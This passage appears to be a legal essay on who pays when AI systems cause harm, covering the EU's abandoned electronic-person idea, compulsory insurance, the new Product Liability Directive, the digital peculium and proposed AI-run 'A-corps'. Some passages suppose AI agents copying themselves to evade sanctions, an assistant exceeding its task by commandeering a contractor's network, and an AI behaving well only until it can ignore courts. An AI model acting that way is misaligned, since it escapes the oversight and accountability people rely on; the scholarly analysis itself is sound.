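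Delvaux answered that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the consequences. She was right about the final text, though her own draft was less carefully worded. The complaint about science fiction is less convincing now. Jahangir wrote in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026) that recent incidents involving AI agents had intensified the argument over who should be responsible. The legal objections have held up better because they don't depend on how capable the machines are.

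Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most worrying of these in a 2017 article, *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person but thought it should not, because people could use the robot to shield themselves from liability and the robot's victims might have nobody worth suing. One of their examples is the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental organization that ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and the British courts held that the states did not owe the council's debts.

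Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of liability law, has examined the same problem in terms of incentives. Damages are supposed to make people careful, but a robot does not fear losing money. Only the people who build, own or run it can respond to the threat of damages. If the robot is liable in their place, they have less reason to make it safe.

### Would compulsory insurance answer them?

A robot with no assets is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what a court awards. The standard reply is that the law can require insurance or minimum capital, as Wagner recognized and Vladeck had already proposed for cars. Capital is a poor way to cover rare accidents. Requiring $1 million in capital for each of the 100,000 cars in the earlier example would tie up $100 billion to cover losses of $3 million a year.

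Insurance is much cheaper because it spreads the risk across the cars, and it answers the objection up to the policy limit. A legislature could set that limit very high, or abolish it for injuries as Britain did in the 2018 Act, which would mostly remove the first objection.

Incentives are harder to fix. Insurance preserves some of them, because an insurer can charge less for a model that has fewer accidents, and buyers who pay the premiums will prefer that model. But insurance can fail to reward improvements that make accidents less severe. If an improvement cuts the cost of a typical injury from $5 million to $2 million, makers who are liable for the whole loss save $3 million per accident. If only the car is liable and its policy pays at most $1 million, the insurer pays $1 million either way, so the premium stays the same and the makers have no financial reason to make the improvement.

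Unlimited cover would restore most of this incentive, provided that insurers price each model separately and know enough to do it well. In February 2017 insurers doubted that they knew enough. In EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade body Insurance Europe argued that compulsory insurance works only with enough claims data, standardized products and plenty of insurance capacity. He saw none of these in robotics and expected high premiums that might keep new products off the market.

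Insurers had an obvious interest in avoiding a blanket obligation, and they now sell cover for robotaxis and humanoid robots, so his objection is weaker than it was. It also applies equally whether or not the robot is a legal person.

Jeanmart's warning about funds is better. He thought producers might lower their safety standards if taxpayers or the whole industry paid for accidents. Suppose ten manufacturers share all losses equally, and one of them could prevent a $1 million accident by spending $300,000. The work is worth doing, but it would save that manufacturer only $100,000 in contributions. A fund can avoid this problem by charging companies with worse records more, though paragraph 59 does not require this.

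The reply therefore works if the insurance cover is high and the premium rises with the risk. But neither condition requires the robot to be a legal person, and the makers could still be liable.

### What the EU did instead

No directive on robotics followed. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* reported one response to Parliament's request, which was that existing EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems legal personality. The group reasoned that the harm these systems cause is generally attributable to existing persons, and that where it is not, new duties for those persons would work better than a new kind of person. An electronic person would also need its own money, which would in effect cap liability and encourage victims to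 look for ways around the cap.

The same experts came close to Vladeck's main proposal. They thought that firms cooperating to supply different parts of one "commercial and technological unit" should sometimes each be liable for the whole loss. This would apply if a victim could show that one of the parts caused the damage in a way that creates liability, but not which part. The rule would solve Vladeck's problem with untraceable sensors and software. Unlike Vladeck, the experts still required something to have gone wrong in a way the law already recognizes.

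Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on AI liability that called legal personality for AI unnecessary. It proposed instead that operators of high-risk AI systems be strictly liable and carry insurance, with compensation for death or injury capped at €2 million. The cap would have created the same kind of shortfall that critics feared from electronic persons, since someone with a €5 million injury would have had to seek the remaining €3 million under other laws.

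The Commission was more cautious. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, under which victims would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The directive would not have helped victims in the cases Vladeck discusses, where nobody is at fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

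### The new Product Liability Directive

The measure that did pass, Directive 2024/2853, updates product liability rules from 1985, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A victim need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

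Article 10 makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. This is close to *res ipsa loquitur*, under which American courts can infer a defect from the accident. The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.

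Another presumption is for complex technology. If the victim's case is excessively difficult to prove for technical or scientific reasons, she needs to show only that a defect is likely. The court then presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. The same rule can apply to whether the defect caused the injury.

Mrs. Arnold would have a better chance under these rules than under the American tests, but she would be far from certain to win. Gentle braking is not an obvious malfunction, but she could argue that a defect is likely because the car did not behave as its engineers intended. The manufacturer would answer that the car was as safe as the public was entitled to expect. If the court agreed, she would get nothing, whereas she would still receive compensation under Vladeck's strict liability.

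HAL, by contrast, would be an easy case of malfunction. But the directive generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can decide whether to keep this defense. Vladeck assumes that nobody foresaw the killings, so HAL's makers would certainly try it. The directive comes closer to his position by presuming defects, but it doesn't cover the accidents he cared about most, in which there is no defect or nobody could have found it.

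It does not adopt his idea of common enterprise liability either. Firms that are liable for the same damage can each be required to pay for all of it, but a sensor maker is liable only if its own sensor was defective. If nobody can tell which component failed, the car's manufacturer may have to pay alone, an outcome Vladeck wanted to avoid.

The directive also has a gap that matters for software agents. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. ActuIA's example is JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist MEP interviewed by Jahangir, wants the EU to try again with AI liability rules, but Parliament has not agreed to do so. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* reported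 in October 2026 that MEPs were split over whether to bring them back.

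## Later proposals for AI with its own assets, and laws against AI personhood

The European Parliament dropped the idea of electronic persons in 2020, but AI agents have revived interest in making machines pay for the harm they cause. These agents are harder to sue than Vladeck's car, which has one body and a license plate, so witnesses can identify it as the car that hit Mrs. Arnold. A software agent can run on many computers, copy itself and hand work to other agents, and it may have stopped running by the time anyone notices the damage.

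Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a hypothetical case set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the route. Before a court could make an AI pay for this, it would have to decide which AI did it, and even the number of AIs involved is unclear.

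### The Roman peculium

Roman law faced a related problem with slaves, whom it treated as property. They had no legal personhood, but many did business for their masters. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund to manage. According to Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, people who dealt with the slave could sue the master. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction, but no more than the fund was worth if the slave had made it while managing the fund. So if a slave with a fund of 1,000 coins bought grain for 3,000 on credit and could not pay, the seller could recover only 1,000, unless the master had ordered the purchase.

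Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, proposed a digital peculium in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). This fund would back the deals a robot makes for its owner, which would reassure the other parties and prevent bad deals from ruining the owner.

The comparison suits trade better than accidents. A grain seller could ask about the fund and refuse credit, but a pedestrian cannot check a car's finances before an accident. Roman law had a separate rule for injuries, under which the master could usually either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Under an equivalent rule, Mrs. Arnold could be given the car, whose value is unlikely to cover her injuries. The peculium is also a poor precedent for personhood, because it worked without making the slave a legal person.

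### Agents that clone themselves

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues also discuss the digital peculium, and credit the legal scholars Heine and Quintavalla with the Roman comparison. They suggest that the law could require AI agents with an identifiable owner to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might cause.

Leibo and colleagues worry more about agents that have no owner, such as an AI that earns enough to pay its own server bills and keeps running for years after its owner dies. That agent lacks a principal more literally than HAL does, since Dave could at least find HAL's makers. The group would let the law treat it as a person for limited purposes. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could face sanctions without having a right to vote. A court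 could seize its operating money or cancel the registration it needs to do business lawfully.

Leibo and colleagues compare this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. They think the law makes this possible by treating the ship as a person. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) disagree in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, arguing that a lawsuit against a thing is only a way to reach absent or unknown owners and gives the thing no legal standing. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person.

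Copying is a problem for either approach. An agent that loses its registration could copy itself, obtain new credentials and carry on, much as the owners of a failed company may reopen under a new name to escape its debts. Humans cannot do this easily because they have one body and other people know them.

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to make evasion harder. One gives each agent a permanent identity and a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves, with systems that look for banned agents in disguise. The other lets an agent operate only within a network of supervisors and colleagues, who share the consequences when it causes harm. A clone would need others to accept the risk of working with it. Under either approach, authorities could record which agent created which and put new copies on probation.

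Much of this depends on the suppliers of the underlying AI models, who would have to check credentials and refuse to serve banned agents. Leibo and colleagues think this is manageable because only a few companies train such models. But a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can no longer check who is running it. Where the checks work, an identifiable company is behind the agent, and the law could simply make that company pay, as in Vladeck's main proposal.

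### How an A-corp would work

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have the most detailed plan for an AI with its own assets. They call it an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Their article cites the European Parliament's electronic persons but not Vladeck.

One or more humans would set up the A-corp and register publicly as its owners. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, but AI systems would run it. Most companies could not be run this way today. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human.

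The owner would give an AI manager a cryptographic key, in effect a signature that nobody can forge, which the manager could use to spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could also issue more limited credentials to other agents. One agent might have permission to inspect a network without changing anything, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with an agent would check its credential against a national registry, which would take a fraction of a second. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the credentials back to the A-corp and its owners.

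Every act under a valid credential would count as the A-corp's own. An ordinary employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting for personal purposes (on a "frolic"), but an A-corp could not, because its agents would have no separate legal existence. This would remove part of the HAL problem. If HAL had used the A-corp's key to order a poisoned meal for the crew, the A-corp could not claim that HAL had stopped working for it.

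Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate the A-corp has legally "done nothing". This part of the rule fits physical accidents badly, because HAL can cut an oxygen hose and a car can brake without using a certificate. To help Mrs. Arnold, the law would also need to make an A-corp responsible for what its machines do physically. Arbel and colleagues recognize that victims like her cannot choose whom they deal with, and they mention a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle as one reason to eventually make registration compulsory. But registration would only help her identify whom to sue.

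### Whether liability can deter an AI

Vladeck wants the insured car to compensate victims but does not suggest that it would drive more carefully to avoid being sued. Arbel and colleagues, by contrast, expect the AI itself to respond to the threat of damages.

The A-corp proposal starts from the observation that an agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. If the A-corp owns these resources and a court can take them as damages, then hurting people interferes with the agent's goal. For example, an AI that manages a warehouse needs money for stock. A large judgment could end the project, so a competent manager would take precautions even if it cared only about inventory.

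The manager would also have a reason to be careful about which other AIs it gives credentials to, since those AIs' mistakes would cost the A-corp money. Some managers will choose badly, but the authors expect their A-corps to go broke while better-run ones stay in business.

This is also their answer to cloning. A copy would come with no assets, so the original would have to share its own. A copy that escaped from the A-corp would struggle to buy computing power, especially if the law punished sellers for dealing with unregistered agents. The answer is reasonable as long as most sellers comply. It would not stop a human accomplice from registering a new A-corp for the clone, although the registry would show who had done it.

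Gerhard Wagner objected to electronic persons on the ground that a robot does not fear losing money. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only needs to recognize that losing the money would prevent it from reaching its goal, and to act accordingly. This is a good reply in principle, but the evidence for it is limited. They point out that AI agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, and they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But responding to a stated penalty in a simulation is much easier than foreseeing a rare accident and the lawsuit that might follow.

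The argument also depends on the A-corp's money staying available for the AI's goals. The authors admit in a footnote that the human owners could pay themselves the money as dividends and close the A-corp. An AI that expected this would have little to lose. The authors suggest that the owners of a successful A-corp might let the AI spend some of the money freely, as a sort of salary.

A more dangerous AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to ignore the courts. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps cannot solve this problem alone. They think a lawful way to acquire resources would make rebellion less attractive and keep more of an AI's assets where courts could seize them.

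None of this would do much about the car that braked gently, because its software made a choice in a fraction of a second and managed no money. An AI that ran a whole fleet might be a better candidate, because it could decide to slow the cars down or keep them off a dangerous street.

### When an A-corp cannot pay

An A-corp could easily be judgment-proof. Arbel and colleagues do not require it to carry insurance or hold a fixed amount of capital, and they would normally limit the owners' losses to their investment. They expect businesses to avoid A-corps that look too poor to cover potential damages. They also rely on courts, which could "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay personally if an A-corp had inadequate capital or served as a cover for fraud. If these safeguards proved too weak, they would accept unlimited liability for owners.

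Piercing the veil is less reliable than this suggests. In one of the cases they cite, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi had severely injured a pedestrian. The complaint alleged that Carlton had divided his taxi business among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that the low insurance was not enough by itself to make Carlton pay, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. A robotaxi company that put each car in its own A-corp would create much the same situation.

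A shortage of money also weakens deterrence. Suppose an A-corp has $200,000 and a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million injury, which it could prevent by spending $10,000. The precaution is worthwhile because the expected harm is $50,000. But the A-corp can lose only the $200,000 it has, so the precaution saves it an average of $2,000. A manager that considered only the A-corp's assets would not take the precaution.

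Compulsory insurance for the full loss could correct this. If the insurer could verify the precaution, taking it would reduce the premium by about $50,000, so the manager would spend the $10,000. Vladeck's insurance requirement would be a useful addition to the A-corp because it would compensate the victim and give the AI a better reason to be careful.

### The case against personhood

The American law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, which he thinks would be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that A-corps would have publicly registered human owners, and that a country like the United States could demand compliance in return for access to its markets and computing power. Such a demand would work only as well as it was enforced.

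Mukherjee and Chang want to keep responsibility with humans. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and it creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for that, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang would have the court examine what goal the AI pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence of the choices its developers and users had made. The court could then work out who influenced what and divide the blame.

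This could make many accidents easier to explain, but it would not help in the cases Vladeck had in mind. The goal, predictions and safeguards of Mrs. Arnold's car would probably look sound, so the court might find nobody to blame, and she would get no compensation.

Arbel and colleagues object to relying on human liability alone. They imagine a law that holds only Walmart liable when a Walmart employee commits murder. People delegate work to AI agents so that they do not have to watch every decision, so punishing them for failing to watch may achieve little. This is a fair criticism of rules based on carelessness, but it is less persuasive against Vladeck's strict liability, because a company that has to pay for its AI's accidents has a reason to train the next version better, even if it could not have supervised the last one.

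Alexander and colleagues consider AI personhood in terms of the law's coherence. They distinguish the personhood of companies, which the law creates and can abolish, from that of human beings, which the law recognizes as already existing. They think AI systems should remain property for now, and that injury law is probably adequate with tools such as strict liability and compulsory insurance. For some future systems with humanlike abilities, they tentatively prefer the human kind of status, which they call "legal identity".

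They object to company-style personhood partly because a company set up for an AI would not be the AI. They give the example of a grandfather who owns an art supply business. He is separate from the business but can control it because he is a person himself. The AI would still be property, with no legal right to control its company. Courts could also dissolve the company or take away its rights, which would be unacceptable if the aim were to protect the AI from something like slavery.

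These are serious objections to company-style personhood as a way of bringing AI into human society, but Vladeck wanted something much more modest. Alexander and colleagues concede that the difference between the AI and its company might not matter if the main aim were to provide a defendant for injury cases. They also see it as an advantage that under company-style personhood, as with the A-corp, lawmakers would not have to settle what counts as a single AI.

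### State laws on AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho statute provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023.

Laws like these would prevent Mrs. Arnold from suing the car as a legal person, but they would leave most of Vladeck's insurance scheme available, including the compulsory cover and the kill switch. The legislature could also repeal the ban or exempt cars from it.

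The effect on A-corps is less clear. Their supporters could argue that the legal person is the company, not the AI that runs it, a distinction Alexander and colleagues also draw. Arbel and colleagues note that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize organizations that make decisions through software. A court in Idaho might accept the argument, or might decide that recognizing an A-corp amounts to granting the AI personhood.

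Kentucky may join these states. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported in September that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative from Lexington, was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The second provision responds to the fear that people will blame their machines to escape responsibility, but a ban limited to criminal liability would not settle who compensates the victim of an accident.
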